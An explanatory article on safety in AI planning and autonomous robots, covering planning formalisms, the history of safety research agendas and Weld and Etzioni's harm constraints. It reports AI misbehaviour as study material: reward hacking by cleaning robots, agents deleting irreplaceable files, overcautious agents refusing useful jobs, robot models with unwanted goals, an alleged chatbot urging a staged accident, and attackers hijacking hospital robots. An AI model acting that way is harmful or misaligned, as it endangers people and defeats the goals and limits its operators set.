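# Safety in AI Planning and Autonomous Systems

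## What a planner does and where harm can enter

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that work out which actions will reach a goal. It began around 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot called Shakey some independence. Shakey got its plans from STRIPS, a program the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971. Planning researchers still describe actions in a simplified form of the STRIPS notation, as Aiello and Georgievski (2024) explain in *Introduction to AI Planning*.

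A planner is a program that takes a goal and a description of the world and returns actions meant to reach the goal. In ordinary control software, such as the program that runs a car wash, the programmer writes every step, and an inspector can read the steps before the machine runs. The programmer of a planner instead describes what the machine can do, and the planner assembles the steps later, for a situation that perhaps nobody has examined. That makes it hard to say beforehand that the machine will do no harm.

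### States, actions and plans

A robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward can serve as an example. Six robots in two Moscow hospitals made more than 4,500 deliveries in three months, 1,170 of them on pharmacy routes, according to Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026).

A state is a description of the world at one moment. A fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false. Six fluents are enough to describe this errand: the robot is at the pharmacy, the robot is at the ward, the medicine is at the pharmacy, the medicine is at the ward, the medicine is on the robot, and the fire door in the corridor is open. The planner stores a state as the list of fluents that are true in it, and any fluent missing from the list counts as false.

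An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true and the fluents it makes false. Here is one action of the robot in full:

- Action: drive from the pharmacy to the ward
- Preconditions: the robot is at the pharmacy; the fire door is open
- Makes true: the robot is at the ward
- Makes false: the robot is at the pharmacy

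If *s* is the set of true facts before the action, the state afterwards is (*s* ∪ add) \ del. The planner adds the facts that the action makes true, removes the facts that it makes false, and leaves everything else unchanged. This matters for safety because the planner treats any change that the description omits as a change that does not happen.

The domain model is the planner's whole stock of such descriptions: which actions exist, when the robot can use each one, and what each one changes. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, in this case the single fact that the medicine is at the ward. A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one. With the fire door open at the start, three steps are enough:

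| Step | Preconditions | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Robot at pharmacy, medicine at pharmacy, door open |
| 1. Load the medicine | Robot and medicine at pharmacy | Robot at pharmacy, medicine on robot, door open |
| 2. Drive to the ward | Robot at pharmacy, door open | Robot at ward, medicine on robot, door open |
| 3. Unload the medicine | Robot at ward, medicine on robot | Robot at ward, medicine at ward, door open |

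The simplest way to find this plan is to search forward. The program lists the actions whose preconditions hold at the start, tries one, computes the resulting state and repeats, backing up when it gets stuck. If the fire door starts out closed, the robot cannot drive through, and the search will add an "open the door" action before step 2. The goal does not require closing the door again, so the longer plan leaves it open. A change like this, which the goal did not specify, is called a side effect.

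A careful person could read every plan the program might return for a toy hospital, but real domains are far too large for that. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of the "load" action alone in a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

Classical planning makes the strong assumptions that the planner has complete information about the starting state, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. The last assumption is false in a hospital, where things constantly change for other reasons. "Complete information" is also weaker than it sounds. The Linköping University lecture slides *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019) point out that the information is complete only relative to the model, which covers the objects and properties somebody chose to specify. If nobody wrote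 a fluent for water on the floor, the planner cannot take a puddle into account.

### When outcomes are uncertain

A robot sent to a ward may not get there, because its wheels slip, a lift is full or a trolley blocks the corridor. The standard way to represent this uncertainty is a Markov decision process. It has states and actions as before, but an action can now lead to several states, each with its own probability. P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of landing in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Each step also has a cost or a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier history. If worn brakes matter, the modeller has to include brake wear in the state.

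A fixed list of steps is little use when a step can go wrong in several ways, so the planner returns a policy, a rule that gives the robot an action for every state. It usually looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a robot can take a busy corridor, which takes two minutes with a 1% chance of bumping into someone, or a service passage, which takes four minutes with a 0.1% chance. If the designer counts a collision as *c* minutes of delay, the corridor takes the equivalent of 2 + 0.01*c* minutes on average and the passage 4 + 0.001*c*. The passage has the lower total only when *c* is above roughly 222, so the robot takes the busy corridor on every trip if *c* is 200 and never takes it if *c* is 250. Someone has to choose *c*, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

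A Markov decision process also assumes that the robot can always determine which state it is in. When its sensors leave the state uncertain, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy chooses actions based on the probability of each possible state.

### "Always" and "eventually"

A classical goal describes only the end of a plan, but many safety requirements apply throughout it. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, has two operators for such requirements. "Always *p*" is true of a sequence if *p* holds in every state, and "eventually *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one. For the hospital robot, one might write "always (the robot is not blocking the fire door)" and "eventually (the medicine is at the ward)". The operators can also be combined, as in "always (if a nurse requests medicine, then eventually the medicine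 is at the ward)".

Someone watching the robot can tell that it has broken the "always" requirement as soon as it parks across the fire door, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. Unless the delivery has a deadline, though, they can never tell that it has failed, because the medicine might still arrive. Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to break it, and a liveness property if it requires something to happen eventually. The technical term "safety" is broader than the everyday word, so "the robot never plays music" is a safety property even though playing music would harm no one.

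### The layers of an autonomous system

The planner is one part of a larger machine. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on planning and acting, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) describe a robot that brings an object to another room, an errand much like the hospital one. Its plan has steps such as "navigate to", "fetch" and "deliver", and one of these breaks down into smaller steps that include "open door". The robot's motors can't carry out "open door" directly, so once the robot reaches the door it has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it, and pull while backing away.

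The work is divided among four layers. Perception turns camera and laser signals into facts such as "the door is open". The planner uses those facts and the domain model to find a plan. The executive carries out the plan by starting and stopping tasks, breaking them into commands, and reacting when something goes wrong. Motor control turns the commands into movements of wheels and arms. Real systems divide the work slightly differently. For example, the Remote Agent, which ran a NASA spacecraft in 1999, had a separate module for diagnosing faults, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

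The planner searches over predicted states, while the executive works with observed ones, and the two diverge over time. Ghallab and colleagues stress that even the observed state is only the robot's information about the world, and some of it may be out of date. The robot may still list a fire door as open because it was open ten minutes ago. Where events are hard to predict, they expect a plan to fail if the robot follows it blindly to the end. A common remedy is to plan some way ahead, carry out a step or two, and plan again.

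Safety requirements tend to involve several layers. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Perception has to detect the pedestrian from sensor signals, the system has to decide to stop, and the brakes have to stop it in time. Engineers may be able to check each layer in its own terms, but combining the results into a claim about the whole robot is harder because the layers represent the world so differently.

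Many machines run without an operator and need no planner. Leahy and colleagues call a system "autonomous" only if people give it just an objective and it decides for itself how to achieve it. They class a robot in an assembly plant as automated, however clever it is, because engineers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict every decision it makes. Ghallab and colleagues use the word more broadly and say that a driverless train operates autonomously, but they too hold that its designer did the deliberating in advance. The designer allows for a certain range of conditions, called the operating envelope, and a person takes over outside it.

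A robot's operating envelope depends partly on the building it works in. Nau's lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025) give the example of Kiva Systems warehouses, where robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor and do little more than execute their plans. Hospitals can also be adapted for robots, to some extent. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the lift manufacturer Schindler has refitted a Swiss hospital so that robots can move laundry, food, equipment and waste around it more easily. But a hospital cannot make its patients as predictable as a warehouse floor, and a robot that shares corridors with them will meet situations that its designers did not list.

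### Safety, reliability and security

Safety engineers understand safety as freedom from losses that people care about, above all injury and death, but also damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to such a loss. Reliability, by contrast, is how dependably a system does what its specification requires. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson (2020) drew on forty years of work in system safety to argue that people keep confusing safety with reliability. Her example is a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while polluting its surroundings.

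A hospital robot can create a hazard even when all its components work. It might deliver all of its thousand boxes on time, but wait for the nurse in front of the emergency exit after each delivery. With a better motor or a faster planner, it would still block the exit and would get there sooner.

A robot that stops whenever anyone comes within five metres will never get through a busy corridor to the ward. It meets the requirement "always (no collision)" but fails "eventually (the medicine is at the ward)". Whether it is safe also depends on its cargo. If the box holds insulin and nobody else is bringing any, the robot contributes to a hazard by standing still.

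Security deals with people who set out to misuse the system. Even if a robot is reliable and its plans are harmless, an intruder can drive it into someone. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes flaws in a server that controls mobile robots in hospitals. The worst flaw could let an attacker take over the robots without logging in, and CISA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The manufacturer began updating every site, and CISA knew of no public exploits aimed at the flaws. An intruder and a bug can cause the same collision, and some protections, such as a mechanical limit on speed, work against both.

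### Where harm can enter

Suppose the robot runs into a patient walking the corridor with a drip stand. The same injury can have quite different causes, and fixing one does little about the others.

The goal given to a planner may be wrong. If a manager asks a robot for as many deliveries per hour as possible and nobody sets a penalty for collisions, the best policy goes straight through the busy corridor, even though every part of the robot works as its makers intended. Leveson traces virtually all accidents involving software to flawed requirements. None of the hundreds she has seen over forty years came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Much of that software presumably followed fixed logic, so the proportion may differ for planners, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to state goals more carefully when a planner will fill in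 the steps.

Harm can also enter through a wrong domain model. The preconditions of the "drive" action above include an open door but nothing about people, so a plan that is flawless in the model can be dangerous in the real corridor. Nau notes that people often write these models by hand, which makes them laborious to debug and sensitive to the writers' initial assumptions. A similar error occurs when the action descriptions are right but the planner has the wrong current state, for example because the perception system fails to detect a person in the corridor. Leveson considers a mismatch between a controller's model of a process and the process itself the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe control actions. Human controllers can have the same problem, as when a driver doesn't brake because they don't see a pedestrian.

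A planner is a program and can have bugs. The hospital's domain model might bar the corridor during visiting hours, but a mistake in the search code could make the planner skip that precondition. A planning algorithm is sound if every plan it returns solves the problem it was given. A sound algorithm can still return a bad plan if the model is wrong, and a proof that the algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements it. Because planning software is so hard to validate, Lussier and colleagues (2007), in *Fault Tolerant Planning for Critical Robots*, assumed that developers would leave faults in planning models and in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide the search, and looked for ways to tolerate those faults.

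Harm can also enter during execution, even when the plan was good. A robot's brakes may have worn down so that it needs three metres to stop where the plan allowed for two. A program that monitors the brakes can report this. But as Leahy and colleagues observe of a car in the same condition, the program cannot by itself determine whether to brake earlier from now on, stop altogether, or drive only where there is less to hit.

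The patient may also have done something nobody expected. She sees the robot slow down, takes this as an invitation to cross, and steps out just as it speeds up again. A classical planner does not account for this, because it assumes that only its own actions change the world. A Markov decision process can include a probability that she steps out, but that probability depends on how she interprets the robot's movements, which the planner is choosing. In *Robot Planning in the Real World*, a report on a workshop of researchers and US government agencies, Alterovitz, Koenig and Likhachev (2014) wanted robots in homes and workplaces to produce consistent and intuitive plans, so that the people around them can safely anticipate where they will move.

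## How safety became a research agenda in planning and robotics

Engineers worried about dangerous software before planning researchers took up the question. *Software Safety* (Leveson, 1986) surveyed what they knew as computers were taking control of processes that could kill people. It described a young research area and emphasised its unsolved problems, some of which were already harming patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reported that the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing or seriously injuring patients.

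Planning researchers had a further problem, because nobody writes a planner's steps in advance.

### The call to arms of 1994

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, put that problem to their colleagues in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), a paper subtitled "a call to arms". The title comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

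They gave two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered and leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent has orders to bring disk use below 90%, and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Neither machine malfunctions. The danger, as Weld and Etzioni saw it, is that an order states only a small part of what the person giving it wants. They asked four questions:

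- How should one formalise the notion of harm?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
- How should an agent resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
- When should an agent prevent a human from harming herself?

Their answer to the first three was a pair of constraints on plans, one that outranks the user's orders and one that yields to them. They rejected other approaches, mostly because they required too much computation. A planner that weighs harms against benefits has to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless was also intractable. A third option was to engineer an agent's reactions so carefully that it never needs to reason about harm, but someone would have to redo that work for every new goal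 and for every user with a different idea of harm. Faster computers have weakened the objections about speed, but the objection about users holds up better because people still disagree about what counts as harm.

Weld and Etzioni only sketched an answer to the fourth question. They called an agent "vigilant" if it stops people from harming themselves, and they saw a primitive form of vigilance in the confirmation message that appears before a user deletes all their files. They expected users to find anything stronger extremely annoying. An agent that doesn't know what people are trying to do may tidy up while they are still working. It may also refuse useful jobs because it is busy looking for dangers. For example, a hospital robot might patrol for wet floors instead of delivering medicine.

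The call rested on the premise that society will reject autonomous agents unless researchers have "some credible means of making them safe". Weld and Etzioni offered no evidence for this. If the premise is true, developers who neglect safety will lose customers, which gives developers a commercial reason to make their agents safe.

Weld and Etzioni kept to classical planning, which assumes complete information and a static world, and they considered relaxing those assumptions the most important open problem. They also left open how the safety of agents relates to Leveson's work on software safety, although Leveson was at the same university by 1993.

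### Checking the planner

In 2005, planning and verification researchers met at ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, to take up the narrower question of how to check a planner before anyone relies on it. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that planners were moving into safety-critical work, but that tools for checking them had received "relatively little attention". Verification means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation that those requirements and models fit the real need and the real world.

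The organisers saw domain models as the main source of trouble. A planner's search engine changes little from one application to the next, but somebody has to write a new domain model each time, and most errors had turned out to be in these models. Few tools helped people build them, and even fewer helped validate a finished one.

Some of the workshop's main examples came from space missions, including the software agent on NASA's EO-1 satellite and the executive of the K9 rover. In their preface, Fox and colleagues discussed inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate models, but not who might get hurt. The focus on space may explain this omission, since an error in a spacecraft's plan can lose the mission but there are no people nearby to injure.

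The series continued in 2009 and 2011. The call for papers for the third edition, ICAPS's *Verification and Validation of Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2011), repeats the complaint about "relatively little attention" almost word for word. Organisers often reuse old calls, so this is weak evidence of six years without progress. By then the workshop had a special journal issue planned and an open session, titled "Darmstadt, we have a problem", on a planning problem inspired by a European Space Agency robot mission.

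### Research priorities and concrete problems

A much wider group of AI researchers took up safety in 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, drew on the discussions at a conference that year, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting their priorities. The document ranges over jobs, law and weapons. For systems that must behave as intended, it divides the research into four areas:

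| Area | What researchers should work out |
|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | How to prevent deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

The argument rests mainly on the distinction between verification and validity. A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified robot can therefore still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a well-known AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and is able to empty its container. It repeatedly dumps the same dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. This behaviour fully meets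 the requirement, and a proof can't catch the mistake because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

The scheme covers both earlier concerns. The planning workshops worked on verification and on validating domain models, and the steamroller on the highway is a failure of validity. Russell and colleagues also quote Weld and Etzioni's premise about rejection. They add attackers and the question of what people can do once a faulty system is running. They do not rank the four areas, so they offer little help to a funder who could pay for only one.

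*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was more selective. It focused on accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The researchers thought that talk of superintelligence had made the subject needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that people could run experiments on straight away. Much of the paper was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

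Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot as their running example. It might knock over a vase because that is the faster route, which is a side effect. It might cover a mess with something it can't see through and collect its reward for a clean room ("reward hacking"). People can't answer a question about every object on the floor, so the robot might throw out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers. Supervising it with so little human time is the problem of "scalable oversight". While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, a failure of safe exploration. Habits it learned in the office might also be dangerous on a factory floor, where conditions differ from those in its training.

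The vase example poses the same problem as the steamroller example. Weld and Etzioni expected somebody to write down what the agent must not disturb, while Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all such things and looked for methods that didn't need a list. Amodei and colleagues discussed the 1994 paper in one sentence, noting that it dealt mainly with classical planning. They praised engineers for formally verifying the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Researchers have since verified properties of some small neural networks, including a family of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, but they cannot yet do this for large models.

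Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), called the agenda a milestone. She had commented on the draft and her institute had funded part of one co-author's work, so she was not a detached observer. Amodei and colleagues treated security, privacy and deliberate misuse as neighbouring subjects, which leaves a gap in the agenda. An intruder who steers the cleaning robot into someone, for example, falls outside their five problems.

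### Assured autonomy

Meanwhile, public funders in the United States were paying for work on "assured autonomy". At a workshop in October 2019, Howard Shrobe tentatively defined it as the expectation that a system trusted to make its own decisions will very probably do what people expect, and can explain its decisions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a programme called Assured Autonomy. Its projects included an underwater robot that follows a pipe or cable and avoids obstacles, using neural networks to interpret its sonar. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report that researchers verified both the networks and parts of the whole system's behaviour.

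The workshop's panel on certification warned that the usual checks would pass systems they had barely tested. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, gives the example of aviation software, which has to meet "code coverage" targets that measure how much of the program the tests have run. A single test can meet such a target for a neural network, because every input passes through the same few lines of code, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the network classifies inputs correctly. The panel asked for monitors that detect false assumptions, safety arguments tailored to each system, and verification that continues after release.

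Todd Humphreys told the workshop that experts agree self-driving cars must be more reliable than human drivers but disagree widely on how much more. He said Elon Musk wanted them to be twice as reliable, Ford a hundred times, and Intel's subsidiary Mobileye a thousand times.

Another panel criticised its own field, saying that designers too often ignored the people who would work with an autonomous system, or added human involvement late as a "band aid". It wanted funders to insist that every team include specialists in human-system integration. The certification panel argued that keeping autonomous systems out of use can also lead to deaths, which complicates the premise of 1994. It cited an estimate of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors, though the estimate does not measure how many of those deaths autonomous machines would prevent.

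### Four agendas since 2024

An IEEE working group limited the grand challenges it published in 2024 to verification. Leahy and colleagues attribute the danger to situations that designers cannot foresee and to legal and ethical expectations that nobody has turned into requirements. They asked for better ways to write requirements and check them across a whole system, and deliberately left out validation, certification and the verification of AI itself. This keeps the agenda manageable, but it also leaves out much of the work of finding out whether the requirements are the right ones. That work is important if Leveson is right that nearly all software accidents begin with flawed requirements.

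A workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 took learned systems as its starting point and brought together AI safety researchers, including those funded by a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning-enabled systems, run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) called for safety to be a design objective from the beginning, alongside accuracy. They found no single definition of safety. A system may reach only safe states or resist attackers and still seem unsafe to the people around it. The setting also matters, since a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

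They also argued that industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, in effect disputing the idea that the market will take care of it. They concluded that safety is a good subject for publicly funded academics. Many of those present were publicly funded academics, so they had a stake in that conclusion.

Farrell and colleagues published their agenda in June 2026, two years after the workshop it came from. They saw the danger in the gap between models and reality. For example, a system might mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. They called for shared case studies, common terminology and ways to combine evidence from proofs, simulations and physical tests. They considered robots in closed factories and warehouses the clearest successes so far, and suggested that for now AI might belong only in parts of a system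 that are not safety-critical.

The newest agenda is *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded the same year. It concerns robot foundation models, large learned models that turn instructions and camera images into robot movements. The institute worries about models that someone has hacked or tricked into causing harm, and about models whose training has left them with goals people do not share. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit at Miami's airport. The man gave up waiting for the truck he was supposed to destroy and went home. The institute argues that a robot could have carried out the attack without him.

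### Is the safety of robot foundation models neglected?

The institute says companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build these models and the robots that use them. About $7.9 billion went to firms that focus on the models and $10.8 billion to makers of humanoid robots. The institute says that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero".

The institute is asking for donations to support this work, so it gains from a low figure, and it presents zero as the amount it knows of, not as the result of a count. The comparison is also lopsided, because the $18.7 billion is everything investors put into these companies, including money for motors, factories and any safety engineers, while the institute's safety figure covers only money set aside for safety. The $18.7 billion also includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, for which robotics is only one of several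 uses.

The institute acknowledges a "rich literature on safe robotics" that goes back decades, but says that almost all of it deals with narrow tasks where safety is easy to define, such as keeping a factory robot from hitting anyone who enters its workspace. Control engineers have long calculated the states from which a machine can still avoid failure, and the institute cites researchers who are already extending this method to learned models.

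The claim has better support from people who were not raising money for the institute. Alur and colleagues consider attacks on robot foundation models understudied. Claire Tomlin, who took part in the workshop, later gave the institute feedback on its white paper, so the two sources are not wholly separate. Farrell and colleagues describe machine learning as "not central" in eight of the eleven case studies that guided their discussions. Few people seem to study what happens inside robot foundation models or how to stop their misuse. Robot safety as a whole is not neglected, and the funding figures do not show otherwise.

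Whether companies will fill the gap depends partly on Weld and Etzioni's old premise. The institute accepts it for failures that customers can see. Published models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests, and the institute expects households to refuse robots that fail so often, which gives developers a strong reason to improve them. That incentive is weaker when a robot does well in tests and causes harm later, because buyers cannot see the problem in advance. Farrell and colleagues observe that the public in certain cities is beginning to accept self-driving cars even though accidents still happen, which suggests that society does not wait for proof of safety before accepting autonomous machines.

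### Where the agendas disagree

Suppose someone tells a home robot to tidy the kitchen, and it throws away a box of heart pills. A verification researcher would look for an engineering fault that a better test would have caught, such as vision software mistaking the box for empty packaging. Amodei and colleagues would look at the objective, which rewarded a tidy kitchen and left out the medicine. The Physical AI Safety Institute would add that the robot may have recognised the pills and been able to say that somebody needed them, but had been trained to prioritise clear worktops.

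These problems need different remedies. Better vision does not help a robot with an incomplete goal, and completing the instruction may not help if a model has learned to pursue something else. For conventional software, Leveson's forty years of accidents suggest that the problem lies in what people asked for rather than in faulty code. The case for misaligned robots rests mainly on forecasts. The institute concedes that today's most advanced AI systems could more easily persuade a human to act than control a robot. It also knows of no evidence that current language models pursue goals like the one in the Gemini case without a long conversation first. It expects the difficulty of controlling robots to disappear as they become more dexterous.

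The agendas also differ widely in their timelines. Farrell and colleagues place certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning more than twenty years away. According to the institute, at least two companies have promised to deliver robots to homes in 2026. Farrell and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of the safety-critical parts of a system, but this is hard in a home robot when one model handles everything from the instruction to the movement of the arm. Conventional engineering can then only add a layer around the model, such as a limit on the arm's speed and force, which would not have saved the pills.

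## Harm as a constraint on plans

A rule against throwing out medicine would have saved the heart pills, provided the robot recognised them. Weld and Etzioni worked out how a planner can obey such rules while building its plan. They offered their method as an illustration of the technical problems that any attempt to formalise harm will involve, and did not claim to have found the right way to do it.

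### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni thought some conditions so hazardous that an agent should never bring them about, whatever its orders. They wrote each prohibition as dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence that may contain variables. In their main example, *C* is "*f* is on tape or *f* exists", where *f* can be any file. An agent under this constraint may delete a file only if it has a copy on tape.

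Let *W*₀ be the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the plan's *j*-th action. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every instance *c* of *C* (here, for every file) and every *j* from 1 to *n*:

if *c* is true in *W*₀, then *c* is true in *W*ⱼ

The agent has to preserve every instance of *C* that was true when it received its instructions, but the constraint doesn't cover instances that were already false. The agent can therefore delete temporary files it has created without backing them up. Before the agent creates such a file, the file is neither on tape nor on disk, so its instance of *C* is false at the start.

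The other constraint, restore(*C*), applies only to the world after the last action, and it makes an exception for the user's goal *G*:

if *c* is true in *W*₀, then *c* is true in *W*ₙ, or *G* implies that *c* is false

An agent under restore("*f* is compressed") may uncompress old mail to search it, but has to compress it again afterwards. Under restore("the door is closed"), the hospital robot that opened the fire door and left it open would plan an extra step to close it.

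A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's goal, just as Asimov's First Law outranks human orders. A restore constraint gives way to the goal, because Weld and Etzioni regarded tidiness as a background wish that a direct order can outweigh. This ranking makes sense if people use dont-disturb for damage that can't be undone and restore for damage that can. A user can later compress a file that the agent left uncompressed, but can't recover a deleted file that had no copy. The definitions don't enforce that division, however, so someone who writes "the blinds are down" as a dont-disturb constraint gets an agent that refuses any order that involves raising them.

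The formula for *restore* is slightly stricter than the accompanying explanation. The formula excuses a mess only if the goal logically requires it. It is not enough that every way of reaching the goal happens to cause one. Weld and Etzioni's algorithm follows the explanation and abandons any clean-up it can't manage.

### Testing each new action

Their planner works backward from the goal. It adds an action when one of the action's effects achieves a condition required by the goal or by an action already in the plan. Before adding the action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint.

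This comparison, which Weld and Etzioni call "violation", returns "false" if the effect cannot break the constraint, "true" if it must, and otherwise the condition under which it would. For example, if the effect is "not *P*" and the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*", the result is "not *Q*", because making *P* false breaks the constraint only when *Q* is also false.

The comparison takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts the action changes and *c* is the number of facts in the constraint. For an action with five effects and a constraint with four facts, that is about twenty comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Ruling out actions leaves the planner fewer options to try, which may speed it up, but it may also lead to much longer plans or keep the planner from ever stopping.

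If the result is anything other than "false", the planner has to choose one of four repairs:

| Repair | When it is available | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action as it is |
| Confront | The action has this effect only under some condition | Adds the action and plans to make the condition false first |
| Evade | The constraint can still hold for another reason | Adds the action and plans for that other reason to be true afterwards |
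| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another |

Confronting would suit a hospital robot whose medicine spills if it drives with its lid open. The planner keeps the "drive" action and adds "the lid is closed" as a goal to achieve first.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's disk is 93% full, the user wants it below 90%, and the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which takes up 5% of the disk. Deletion has the effect "paper.tex does not exist", and the violation test returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start, and it cannot confront it, because deletion removes a file under all conditions. It can evade the problem by making sure the file is on tape, so the plan becomes to copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.

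If the tape drive is broken, the planner has to reject the deletion and look for another way to free the space, perhaps by deleting a file that is already backed up. If there is no such file, it finds no safe plan, so the disk stays at 93% and the agent refuses the user's order.

The first repair, as Weld and Etzioni word it, has a loophole. Suppose a thesis exists only on tape. The agent copies it to the disk, wipes the tape to reuse it, and later deletes the disk copy. Wiping the tape passes the test because the thesis is on the disk then. Deleting the disk copy also passes, because "the thesis is not on the disk" was true at the start and the planner can disavow it. The thesis is now gone, although its instance of *C* was true at the start, so the plan violates the definition. To close the loophole, the planner would have to check that the whole instance of *C* was false at the start,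 not just that this one effect was already true.

For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then runs the violation test on that plan and adds a clean-up goal for everything the plan disturbs. Cleaning a countertop can drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner also tests the clean-up actions and plans either to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs.

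The weakness is that the planner chooses how to reach the goal before it plans the cleanup. If two actions would both achieve the goal and the planner picks the one that leaves a permanent stain, the second phase cannot switch to the other. Weld and Etzioni report that this never happened in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Actions are less often reversible in a hospital, where a robot may be carrying a blood sample.

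### When a rule is already broken

Planning competitions describe their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Weld and seven others wrote the original 1998 version, which included safety constraints. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, the version for the 2000 competition omitted them, along with other features that nobody had used in the competition. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) presents a later version with constraints on the whole course of a plan. Modellers can put these constraints in the domain model itself to express safety conditions and legal rules that every valid plan must respect.

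The PDDL3 counterpart of dont-disturb(*C*) is "always *C*". Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define it as true of a sequence of states if *C* holds in every state, including the first. Their programs translate such constraints into ordinary preconditions, so that a planner that doesn't support constraints can still satisfy them. For each action, the program computes the weakest condition that must hold beforehand for *C* to hold afterwards, and adds it to the action's preconditions. Under the rule "block 1 is never on the table", for example, the action of putting down a block gets the precondition that the block is not block 1. Weld and Etzioni's planner makes the same calculation when it evades a threat.

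The two kinds of constraint have different effects when *C* is already false in at least one case at the start. In Weld and Etzioni's example, an agent must keep all of the user Gore's files protected from readers, but one is already readable before the agent acts. A dont-disturb constraint prohibits the agent from exposing any more files. With an "always" constraint, Mantenoglou and colleagues' method immediately classifies the problem as unsolvable, because no later action can undo a violation in the first state.

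Suppose a hospital requires its basement fire doors to be closed, and a porter has propped one open. The constraint "always (every basement fire door is closed)" would leave the planner with no valid plan, even for carrying a sandwich between two rooms on the fourth floor. Under the dont-disturb version, the robot would deliver the sandwich and leave the porter's door as it was. In a large building some rule is probably broken at any given time, so an "always" constraint could stop all deliveries. But a planner that reports the open door at least alerts someone to it, which the dont-disturb version does not do. PDDL3 also lets a modeller require that a condition hold from a stated time onwards. If the doors must be closed from ten minutes after the start, the robot can plan to close the open one.

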